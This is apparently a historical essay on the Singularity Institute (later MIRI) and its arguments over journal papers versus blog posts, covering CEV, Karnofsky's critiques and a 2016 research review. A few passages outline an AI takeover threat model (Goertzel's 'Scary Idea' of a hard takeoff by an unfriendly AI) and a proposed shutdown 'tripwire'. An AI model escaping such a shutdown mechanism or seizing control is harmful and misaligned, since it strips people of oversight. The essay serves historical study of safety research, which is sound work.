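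He then listed sources in *Beginning resources for CEV research* on how human motivation works, whether people's extrapolated wishes would converge and what "should" means, because he wanted a more up-to-date starting point than the 2004 essay. With Louie Helm, who had persuaded him to apply for the fellowship, he also wrote the kind of paper he had recommended. In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommend "ideal preference theories of value" as a promising approach to machine ethics. They had first posted a draft on LessWrong, where it drew comments like those a referee might make. One reader of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* complained that the introduction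 was little more than a longer abstract and that the paper ended without a conclusion. There was also a request to cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to share.

### The objections philosophers had already made

Muehlhauser and a co-author using the name crazy88 later examined the known objections in a LessWrong post, and MIRI put a citable version on its website in May 2013. They compared CEV with what the philosopher Connie Rosati calls Ideal Advisor theories, which go back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and include those of John Rawls and Peter Railton. These theories hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would advise them to pursue. The ideal version gives advice rather than choosing for itself because its needs are different. For example, someone who wants to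 see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed person already knows them.

David Sobel had published four objections to such theories in 1994. The first is that people change, so one person has many ideal versions, formed at different times, which may give conflicting advice.

The next two objections concern how an ideal version could learn enough to judge. Sobel argued that some lives can only be evaluated by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. The ideal version would therefore have to live each possible life in turn, forgetting the others, and then get all its memories back. By then its outlook might have changed so much that it could no longer tell what each life had been worth. The process might also drive it insane.

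Finally, the ideal version might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide the person would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 thought all four objections seemed to threaten CEV, but that CEV was better placed than Ideal Advisor theories to answer them. An Ideal Advisor theory is meant to define what is good for a person, so it needs a plausible answer in every case. CEV only has to help an AI find out what people value, accurately enough for the future to go well. They considered a model inspired by Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they can settle their differences by voting and trading. No member has to live several lives, so the problems with amnesia and insanity do not arise in the form Sobel described.

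The model does not clearly resolve the worry that ideal versions of a person would want the ordinary person dead, and it creates new problems. Members of the parliament could misjudge lives they had never lived, and a random selection might fill it with versions who had gone mad. If the simulations were accurate enough, they might be people to whom the AI's makers had moral obligations.

A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that the problem of conflicting versions had been on CEV's agenda from the start, because the 2004 essay had proposed evaluating a spread of possibilities. That is fair, but as Muehlhauser later pointed out, the essay has no citations. Readers therefore could not have learned from it that Sobel had published the problem ten years earlier, or what other philosophers had said in response.

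A longer comment, apparently also Yudkowsky's, explained that the philosophical version left out a definition of value that a program could compute. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless until someone has defined winning in such a form, and an AI needs something similar from a theory of value. The commenter also remarked that major philosophers were apparently now reading the post. If so, a blog post written in the language of philosophy had started to get Muehlhauser the outside attention he wanted.

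### The strategic plan of August 2011

The institute soon made publishing research official policy. Its strategic plan of August 2011 listed "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity" first among four priorities for 2011–2012, ahead of outreach and fundraising, a more effective organisation and the Singularity Summit. The institute expected publications to make direct progress on its mission and improve its credibility, which would help it raise money and collaborate with the most talented researchers. These reasons resemble Muehlhauser's arguments about donors, credibility and able outsiders, but the institute did not mention the criticism that publication might bring. It also did not mention his post, and since Salamon had wanted journal papers in 2009, it may have reached the same view without him.

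The rest of the plan suggests that the institute was thinking more about its reputation than about having its work reviewed. The plan lists "public-facing academic deliverables" as a way to attract people and money, along with a better website and high-quality videos, rather than as a way to solve research problems. It does not mention journals or peer review. The Oxford chapter on AI risk appears beside CEV and *Creating Friendly AI* under "foundational publications", and donors could not tell from the list that only the chapter had been through an academic publisher.

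The institute also set no deadlines or target number of papers. If its income stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI research. The institute would hire two more full-time researchers only if fundraising grew by $500,000. It released the plan as part of an effort to be more transparent, according to MIRI's *Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), and invited supporters to comment. MIRI later marked the plan as obsolete and replaced it with priorities for 2013.

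## The case for blog posts and working papers

Yudkowsky thought Muehlhauser wanted to write for the wrong readers. Commenting on *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, he asked whether people agreed that a philosophy journal paper would let academics discuss an idea "without losing face", but that the author would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who actually wanted to understand the idea, including the philosophers. If so, the institute would have to write up each idea twice, and the journal version would only help its reputation.

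Several people disagreed. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's journal articles needed rewriting before anyone could understand them. He found ordinary academic philosophy much easier to read than the CEV essay, though he admitted this might be because he read so much philosophy. Another reader was baffled that Yudkowsky, who often cited academic philosophers, could mean it. A mathematician said that philosophy of science, the area of philosophy he knew best, was generally very easy to understand. He said difficult vocabulary often just means a subject is deep, and that he often had more trouble with papers in his own field than in biology.

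Yudkowsky then conceded that Bostrom wrote clearly and that the CEV essay needed rewriting. He said he had asked his question because of a paper by David Sobel that Muehlhauser had linked to. He had hoped to find details in it on how to define an extrapolated volition, but he gave up after a couple of pages and decided not to go on unless someone produced a readable version. Muehlhauser told him this was wise, although he considered the paper one of the major works on the subject. Yudkowsky's complaint about the prose was fair, but Muehlhauser later thought Sobel's objections were a threat to CEV, so somebody at the institute needed to read Sobel's work.

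### The audience Yudkowsky wanted

Yudkowsky mainly argued that only two audiences mattered: the general public, and researchers competent to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. He thought the institute could probably ignore anything philosophers had written for each other, and that a philosopher with something to contribute could rewrite it in plain English. He would also reject any work that did not assume ethics can be explained in terms of natural facts, because nobody could turn a theory without that assumption into a computer program.

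This is a strong argument if one accepts the institute's view of the danger. The people who build the first very powerful AI will decide what goals it has, and a philosopher who agrees with the institute makes no difference unless those people listen to him. The institute had very few writers and did not know how much time was left. Yudkowsky agreed that there was some case for reaching AI researchers indirectly, through philosophy journals, but he did not want anyone to mistake this for the real goal.

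Muehlhauser answered that the AGI researchers Yudkowsky had in mind also read journals, namely *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*. Even the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which was new and less strict, expected much the same style. People who worked on decision theory, which the institute needed for Friendly AI, published in various philosophy journals. He also defended some of the philosophers' jargon as useful, such as the terms that distinguish correcting someone's beliefs about means from changing their ends.

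He gave no evidence about who read these journals, and *Minds and Machines* was a poor example, since he had listed it under machine ethics, not AGI, when he sorted journals by subject elsewhere in the same discussion. Still, he was probably right that work from academic publishers could reach AI researchers. Russell and Norvig had already cited Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter in their AI textbook, although it had appeared in an edited book, not a journal.

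### Muehlhauser changes his mind

Muehlhauser had second thoughts once he reached the Bay Area, and on 10 April 2011 he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He gave four brief reasons. Articles on websites seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good than similar work in journals. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. They also had to get past biased reviewers and journals that disliked novelty. Finally, working with established academics and influencing them was easier than going through the publishing process oneself.

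A reader complained that the March post had been well argued but this one gave people no way to judge whether Muehlhauser was right to change his mind. Muehlhauser replied that he probably would not take the time to elaborate. Asked whether the reasons were new to him or had only become more persuasive, he said both.

Muehlhauser elaborated in December, a few weeks after becoming executive director, when he answered questions from LessWrong on video. A user called quartz asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser at first took this as a question about journals, and said that the lack of journal articles had been his largest concern when he first became involved. He now thought that most of what the institute published should be blog posts and working papers, because its staff did not need tenure and were trying to solve hard problems quickly.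 He would turn a working paper into a journal article only when the effort and delay were not too great.

Muehlhauser also repeated four of his five earlier reasons for publishing in journals. He left out the argument that publication would invite useful criticism. A reader had suggested it in the comments in March, calling it the main purpose of any publication, and Muehlhauser had added it to the post.

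### Journals, or only waiting for journals

An author can post a draft online and also submit it to a journal, so some of these reasons don't count against journals. In the video, Muehlhauser said that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and the preprints on Bostrom's website than read the journals. But a preprint is usually a draft of something the author means to publish, and a reader of the April post pointed out that Bostrom's had presumably later appeared in journals. Muehlhauser replied that many of Yudkowsky's papers were never meant for academic publishers and still had a large impact. That is a reason to put work online, but it doesn't show that readers would have trusted Bostrom's preprints as much if he had never published in journals.

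The delay is also mostly a problem for authors who wait for publication before sharing their work. Muehlhauser estimated it at four months to two years, and another reader, who had found figures for several journals, thought the average was well over a year and approaching two. An institute worried about running out of time could not reasonably keep an argument private for that long. But if it posted the draft as soon as it was finished, other people could start working on it, and the journal version could follow later.

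This depends on the journal allowing the author to post a copy. One LessWrong reader went through the fifteen or so journals Muehlhauser had recommended in March and found only two that seemed to be free to everyone, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. He warned that authors might have to pay a fee or give up the right to publish the article elsewhere. Someone else thought the fees were trivial compared with the months an author would already have spent on the paper.

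Journal publication takes time that a writer could spend on a new paper, which is a real argument against it, but the amount of time is harder to judge. Muehlhauser said that most of a writer's time often goes into small changes after a journal has accepted the article, and that this can take dozens of hours. In March he had described the work very differently, as a long search through hundreds of articles and books to learn what other people had already said. A good working paper needs that search just as much. When a reader of the April post asked how much extra work it would take to make an existing article fit for a journal, nobody gave a figure. Some of the extra work would also have improved the paper, as the reader who defended peer review had said.

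The objection about reviewers is the hardest to get around by posting a draft. An author can post a strange idea online unchanged, but may have to tone it down or leave it out to get a paper into a journal. The institute's ideas were strange by academic standards. But a reviewer who rejects a paper for being odd may also have noticed that its argument is weak, and the author is badly placed to tell whether that happened. Neither the April post nor the video mentions any institute paper rejected for its strangeness. One commenter in March thought most journals reviewed papers without knowing who had written them, so the authors' lack of a university post would not matter.

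Working through established academics is a way to get ideas into journals while somebody else does most of the work. Muehlhauser's example was Carl Shulman. A reader asked whether the institute would still be publishing in journals if Shulman was a co-author. Muehlhauser agreed that it would, but said that most papers so far had only thanked Shulman in the acknowledgements. The ideas may spread just as well this way, but a donor or a sceptical professor would see an Oxford author's name on the paper and give the institute little credit. Another reader asked whether FHI and the Singularity Institute had divided the labour, with only FHI writing for journals. Muehlhauser said in December that he loved FHI's work and was happy when other people published on these subjects in journals, because prestige drew attention to neglected topics.

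### The Polymath Project and decision theory

To show what fast research looked like, Muehlhauser read out a passage from *Reinventing Discovery*, a book by the physicist Michael Nielsen. In January 2009 Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, chose an important unsolved problem and invited anyone to help him solve it in the comments on his blog. He called this the Polymath Project. Nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician in British Columbia, suggested an easier version of the problem that might help them understand the original. An Arizona schoolteacher replied fifteen minutes later, and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, three minutes after that.

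By Nielsen's count, 27 people wrote 800 comments over the next 37 days, totalling more than 170,000 words. They proposed ideas, made mistakes in public and corrected them quickly. Gowers then announced that he was confident they had solved a harder problem that included the original as a special case, though months of tidying up remained.

Muehlhauser was right that this was faster than any journal could have been. But Gowers began with a precisely stated problem, and the people working on it could all recognise a correct step. Few questions about Friendly AI were like that. It was unclear what would count as a correct account of what humanity would want if it knew more, and a wrong answer might go unnoticed for years. The months of tidying also matter, because Muehlhauser was telling the institute to avoid that kind of work, and a proof that exists only in 800 comments is very hard for a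 newcomer to check. Polymath is a good argument for doing research openly online, but not for leaving the result there.

Muehlhauser then said that the institute had already done the same thing, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had written a few blog posts about open problems in decision theory, and LessWrong readers had proposed solutions and improved them. The work had continued in a workshop and on a mailing list, where, he said, people were making original progress "quite rapidly" without going through journals.

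Decision theory was the institute's best candidate for the comparison with Polymath, because its problems can often be stated mathematically. According to Murray, Visiting Fellows had worked on it too. But Muehlhauser, who was speaking to supporters as the institute's director, did not name a problem that anyone had solved. Two Fields medallists had taken part in Polymath, and Gowers, who had set the problem, said it was solved. Muehlhauser mentioned no decision theorist from outside the community who had looked at LessWrong's results. In March he had told Yudkowsky that the audience for decision theory was in the philosophy journals. If so, the people best able to check the work were unlikely to come across it on a blog.

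Muehlhauser thought that working in person could be faster than working over the internet. Asked what the institute would do with $100 million, he said it would try to hire the world's best mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, because many things go faster when such people work in one building.

### Too few people to write

The institute would have struggled to publish much in any form, because hardly anyone there could write up its work. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the March comment that only "Carl Shulman and myself" could produce papers for journals. Muehlhauser, replying to him elsewhere in the discussion, repeated the point with the words "as you said". Muehlhauser had also noticed that nobody at the institute seemed to have trained mainly in philosophy. He thought the institute had been wise to spend its money on mathematicians and fundraisers, but this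 left it short of people who knew the academic literature.

By December, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". He said the conceptual work was done and asked anyone who could turn it into working papers, or perhaps journal articles, to email him. He had added to the shortage of people to write them by giving up his research post to become director.

He did not list the papers, and his number was a guess made while he was recruiting. The thinking was also probably less complete than he said. People often find gaps in an argument only when they try to write it down. Shulman had also found it much harder than expected to get skilled people to make progress on the papers the institute had promised donors.

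The estimate also weakens the argument that blog posts made the ideas available sooner. Muehlhauser said that the material for these papers was in blog posts, emails and people's heads. Outsiders could use only the blog posts. The open problems in Friendly AI were not fully available to outsiders either. Muehlhauser named several in the video, such as how an AI that can edit its own source code should make decisions, and how to give an AI preferences about the outside world rather than about a reward signal. He wanted to explain them in full technical detail, but the institute lacked the researchers and the money. Journals did not cause this delay, since the explanations were not on the institute's own website either.

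When Muehlhauser asked quartz to explain the question about rigour, quartz said he wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, as good as the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser liked the idea but thought such a book should not explain how to build a dangerous AI, just as nobody should publish instructions for making a deadly virus. If the institute ever had results of that kind, it would have to keep them off its blog as well as out of the journals.

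### The argument over papers in 2012

In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, argued that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. The institute had published several in the previous few months. Vance was glad that people were writing the ideas down and did not claim that papers were worthless, but gave eleven reasons why they were bad for exchanging and criticising ideas.

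Several of Vance's points were familiar from Muehlhauser's posts, including the publication delay and journals' bias against unusual views. Vance added that a single article often cost more than $30 to read, and that a serious project might need hundreds of them. LessWrong, by contrast, could handle long, careful criticism quickly. When Karnofsky posted a critique of the institute there, Yudkowsky published a full reply in about three weeks. Vance also could not remember ever being convinced of an informal philosophical argument by an academic paper, and pointed out that neither the community nor its main ideas about AI had come from academia.

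Muehlhauser replied on 20 June. He agreed that papers were a poor place for discussion, but said that nobody at the institute was using them for that. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano, and they had covered more than would fit in a twenty-page paper. Most of the institute's papers borrowed heavily from mailing lists and LessWrong posts. Staff usually put them online as soon as they had written them, without waiting for the publisher.

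Papers were meant to reach people who had not been part of those conversations. Muehlhauser repeated some of his reasons from March 2011, which were that peer review filters work for busy readers and that papers reduce repeated explanations and bring prestige. He added that papers would show the institute could do serious research. He also valued writing them because it forced him to write clearly and connect his claims to the existing evidence. He said readers of the long debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five different ways and had no references to check the claims against.

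Vance asked for names. Muehlhauser said he was still gathering data and did not have permission to share most of it, but he mentioned Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had become interested in existential risk through a paper by Bostrom. Another commenter said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. These cases show that papers could win people over, which Vance had doubted. They are weaker evidence for publishing in journals, because Bostrom also posted his papers on his own website, and an equally clear working paper might have had the same effect.

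Vance suggested that the institute could write well-organised blog posts with references instead. Muehlhauser replied that this was harder than it sounded, especially for Yudkowsky, and that someone who had done all that work might as well turn it into a paper. Readers with academic experience added that researchers mostly discuss their work in person, by email and at conferences, then publish so that other people have a settled version to cite. Several also corrected Vance's claim that papers encourage authors to start from a conclusion and then look for arguments. They said that authors usually write the abstract last, even though it puts the conclusion at the start of the paper.

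Vance did not think conversation was enough either, because only a few people can take part, it leaves no record, and nobody can stop for three hours to think. Vance favoured a wiki on AI risk, which people could correct and extend. Muehlhauser had proposed one the month before and thought that turning parts of papers into wiki articles would take little extra work.

In the same exchange, Muehlhauser said that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts on journals. He had certainly changed his mind in April 2011, when he went from urging the institute to spend resources on journals to listing reasons not to. His views in December 2011 and June 2012 differed mostly in emphasis. Both times he thought that the research itself should happen elsewhere, and that staff should publish in academic venues when it did not take too many resources. In December he was explaining why the institute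 published so little in journals, and in June he was defending the papers it had begun to produce.

His opinion of peer review did improve. In the video he had described it mainly as an obstacle, but by June he had been through it with two book chapters. Some of the reviewers' comments were useless and he ignored them. Others were helpful, and he said they made the chapters significantly better.

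He had also come to expect less from papers as a way of doing research. In March 2011 he had hoped that journal articles would attract able outsiders to help solve the Friendly AI problem and find mistakes in the institute's views. In June 2012 he still hoped to attract such people, but his list of reasons to publish did not include criticism, and he remarked that he had not even thought to mention original research. If a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that the institute did not consider improvements, he would take the paper elsewhere. This was a sensible way to save time, but it left the institute to decide which criticisms deserved an answer, just as Yudkowsky had been free to dismiss Emil Gilliam's.

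## The case that papers alone would not show competence

Muehlhauser told Vance in 2012 that papers would show the institute could do serious research. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell thought papers would not be enough. He already believed that AI could be dangerous, and wanted to know whether the people at the institute were likely to make it less dangerous. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had called for serious discussion of AI's enormous risks and benefits, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

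### From rare ability to visible success

When Karnofsky interviewed Murray and other staff in February 2011, he told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that Friendly AI, if somebody built it first, would do an astronomical amount of good. He suspected that the institute's work would not help, but he gave this intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research. He was more troubled that people better placed to judge mostly ignored the institute's arguments, or disagreed with them for the same reasons he did.

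He also had little sense of whether the institute had the right team. He saw almost no achievements of the kind that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, important publications or commercially viable inventions. The institute had some publications, but they were in philosophy, which he thought "of questionable relevance".

Karnofsky reasoned that the institute was asking donors to believe in people with rare insight, ability and rationality, and that such people should be able to use those gifts to achieve successes an outsider could recognise. A patent would be one such success, though he did not think anyone needed one to make AI safe. Pursuing successes of this kind would also hold the staff to a standard other than their own intuitions.

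A few difficult successes would have been good evidence of ability, because people without it rarely achieve them. A lack of successes is weaker evidence against a team that has been busy with something else, which was roughly the staff's defence. They said the institute had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which they thought could have taken off, until he decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Outsiders can't easily tell a project that was wisely abandoned from one that failed. Karnofsky didn't object to people changing their minds, but said that as an outsider he would wait for the achievements, however good the reasons for the delay. The staff called that fair.

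The staff told Karnofsky that they were challenging themselves by trying to publish in academic journals and through Vassar's proposed "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. They were less willing to produce patents and inventions, because anything useful for building AGI might help somebody build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested that they work in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, where real insight into AGI ought to bring them money and prestige. They disagreed but said they might change their minds.

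Harmless work was harder to tell apart from dangerous work than Karnofsky supposed. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's large language models, came out of 2017 research on machine translation. Still, the staff's position made the institute very hard to judge, because it gave them a reason to hold back work that could have proved their ability.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the quality of the team hardly mattered, because even a minute chance of saving humanity was worth paying for. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", a nickname for arguments in which a large enough payoff is supposed to outweigh any improbability. The staff said they rejected it too, which meant they had to show they were competent. Their supporters may not have agreed, since Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met had relied primarily on this argument.

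### Tallinn vouches for the team

When asked who endorsed them, the staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The staff said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, together with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

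In the edited transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed on, Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew only some of its research, and that its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. He said many AI developers he had talked to were unaware of it, and added in a later email that developers who did know about it often knew because of the institute's work.

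If Tallinn was right, that was a real achievement, but not the kind Karnofsky was looking for. Tallinn said that tools were clearly more valuable than awareness, and he wanted the institute to try to build some, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky wondered whether this team could build such things. Tallinn, who had been programming for most of his life, vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problems they would have to solve. But he was a donor who had not followed much of the research, and his endorsement did not persuade Karnofsky.

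Tallinn also disagreed that the institute should produce something commercially viable. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's work to the search for a cure for a terminal disease. Nobody would insist that such a cure have another use. This is a good reason not to have the staff write translation software. But Karnofsky was asking for evidence of the staff's competence rather than a second use for their work, and the danger Tallinn described is a good reason to want that evidence.

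Amodei had a different doubt, which better credentials could not have settled. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Both were suggesting that even a brilliant team could be working too early or on the wrong problem. Karnofsky wrote to Tallinn afterwards that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

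### Goertzel's search for the argument

To persuade anyone on the substance, the institute needed a clear argument, and the researcher Ben Goertzel had already complained that he could not find one. Goertzel was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008. He had held the title of director of research at the institute, though he directed only OpenCog, and he was still an adviser. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. People influenced by the institute had been pressing this claim on him in his blog comments, and one of them compared going ahead with such a project to committing the Holocaust.

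Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He said he had not seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere and offered to correct his post if someone sent him a link. In the meantime he pieced one together from what he had read and heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
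3. Once AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden intelligence explosion, is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He agreed that this made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but was much more doubtful about the others. He thought human values had proved fairly robust as they changed over time, and that AI would become capable of a hard takeoff gradually, after it had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human.

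Goertzel had a stake, because he would have to stop building OpenCog if the Scary Idea were true. But his complaint that the argument was missing could be valid even if he was wrong about AI. Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter on AI risk had been in print for two years by then, and if Goertzel's reading was as complete as he said, he had not found the argument there.

### Karnofsky's verdict in 2012

By May 2012 Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and talked at great length with the institute's supporters, and he no longer thought his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), posted on LessWrong, he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He disputed its ideas about AI and also gave several reasons to doubt the organisation itself.

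He took the weakness of the institute's arguments as evidence against its competence. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals, yet despite an enormous amount of writing, he had never seen a clear answer to his basic objections. People had referred him to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon as the clearest up-to-date statement of the institute's position, but he thought it relied on one of the assumptions he was questioning. He was still unimpressed by the endorsements. After watching Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute's specific views.

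He thought the institute produced few publications per person. Its staff appeared to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other things that neither advanced the theory of Friendly AI nor reached the people likely to build AGI. He welcomed the strategic plan and the new monthly updates, but thought that goals like "publish more papers" were too vague to measure anyone by.

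Karnofsky also saw no good evidence that the staff were unusually rational, as they seemed to believe. He enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but pointed out that someone can write good essays about what makes a basketball player great without being able to play. He worried that the staff's belief in their own rationality encouraged them to blame other people's poor reasoning for rejections of the institute's arguments, instead of improving the arguments.

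In 2009, somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its budget for that year. Karnofsky thought a theft of that size pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In a longer reply he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, said that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and admitted that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality. He thought commercial products would distract the institute from its work. As for the lack of research, he said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a large enough pool of interested people to recruit from, so the institute had concentrated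 on building a movement first.

His best evidence of outside recognition was Russell and Norvig's textbook, which discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro and ignored the older and much larger field of machine ethics. Russell and Norvig were better judges of AI research than Thiel or Tallinn. Their attention shows that they thought the problem was worth discussing, but it is weaker evidence of whether the institute could solve it.

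Muehlhauser also said he was improving the management, and that three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organisation. A commenter who had once offered to help with the administration remembered the Visiting Fellows' points system as rewarding conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but not finding and fixing problems in the organisation. If that is right, the institute was encouraging its volunteers to write papers when it badly needed managers.

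Karnofsky appreciated the replies but did not change his recommendation. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit as accomplishments, and Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient. He argued that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its team has to be. Donors can check whether an organisation that sets out to answer one technical question has produced the results it promised, but if it wants to reduce AI risk in general by building a community, they have little to judge except its people. Muehlhauser thought it was enough for the institute to compare well with other groups working on AI risk, whereas Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations.

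### The review of MIRI's research in 2016

Karnofsky later reassessed the institute's work as executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. The institute, by then called MIRI, had made technical research its main activity in 2013. Open Philanthropy awarded it $500,000 in August 2016, although Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

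This time the evaluators could test the research directly. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers and results. Most were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the written papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The two investigators, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, were unlikely to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Dewey, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, had once been a Research Associate of the institute. Beckstead was one of the people Muehlhauser had named as having come to existential risk through a paper of Bostrom's.

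The reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving these problems was crucial to making AI safe. A 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, published in the proceedings of a conference on computer-assisted proof, was the clear exception on quality. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

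Open Philanthropy treated its verdict as uncertain, and there were reasons to. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. And the sample deliberately favoured newer staff, so the review is poor evidence about the people at the institute in 2009–2011.

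MIRI received the money partly for what Tallinn had praised, its early work on the "value alignment problem" (giving an AI goals that match human values). MIRI had been writing about this in depth since 2001, when very few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers agreed that it deserved some support for that work. But they also worried about its limited contact with universities, and thought its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

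Later grants were larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, and Good Ventures lists another recommendation of $2,652,500 over two years. In the 2017 announcement, Open Philanthropy repeated the earlier doubts about the research and the difficulty of judging it, so the size of the grants is a poor measure of what the reviewers thought of the papers.

### What more journal papers could have changed

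Goertzel was looking for premises that were stated and defended. More papers could have met his complaint if referees had insisted on such premises. An equally careful essay on the institute's website could also have met it, because he was asking only for a link.

Papers would also have raised the institute's output, which Karnofsky criticised as low in 2012. But they would have provided the outside check he wanted only if the institute had set itself a target and treated rejections as possible evidence against its work. Muehlhauser's policy of taking a paper elsewhere when a journal asked for too many revisions weakened that check.

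The kind of paper mattered more than the number. Karnofsky had already discounted philosophy, and most of the journals Muehlhauser recommended for CEV in March 2011 were philosophy journals or close to it. After the 2012 post, a LessWrong commenter told one of the institute's writers that his papers had seemed "fluffy" because they argued for things the commenter thought obvious, such as that human-level AI was likely before 2100. The commenter had come to see them as valuable outreach. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper impressed its reviewer because it was difficult technical work.

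No number of papers would have answered Karnofsky's doubts about the theft, or his and Amodei's doubts about whether the research would matter at all. In 2012 Karnofsky imagined that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, rather than a journal's two or three referees, had checked the institute's argument that its AI was Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute switched the AI on, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

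## What fellows and staff wrote for conferences, 2009–2010

The institute's staff and Visiting Fellows were giving papers to academic audiences before Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued about journals in 2011. Most of the papers went to the Computing and Philosophy conferences, where philosophers and computer scientists discuss subjects such as information ethics and robot ethics. The European conference met in Bellaterra, Spain, in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010, and the Asia-Pacific conference met in Tokyo in October 2009.

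Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, ran a track on the "technological singularity" at both European meetings. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers*, the 2009 papers had a chance of appearing in a special issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The 2010 topics listed in the Foresight Institute's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* included "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence". Eden (2010) asked what exactly the singularity hypothesis claimed and whether anyone could refute it. The track suited the institute well, so acceptance there is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at a general AI conference would have been.

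In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman encouraged LessWrong readers to submit to the Munich track. He offered to discuss their ideas and drafts, and said the institute might pay for travel. He thought good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce existential risk, but poor ones could do the opposite.

### The papers and how they got in

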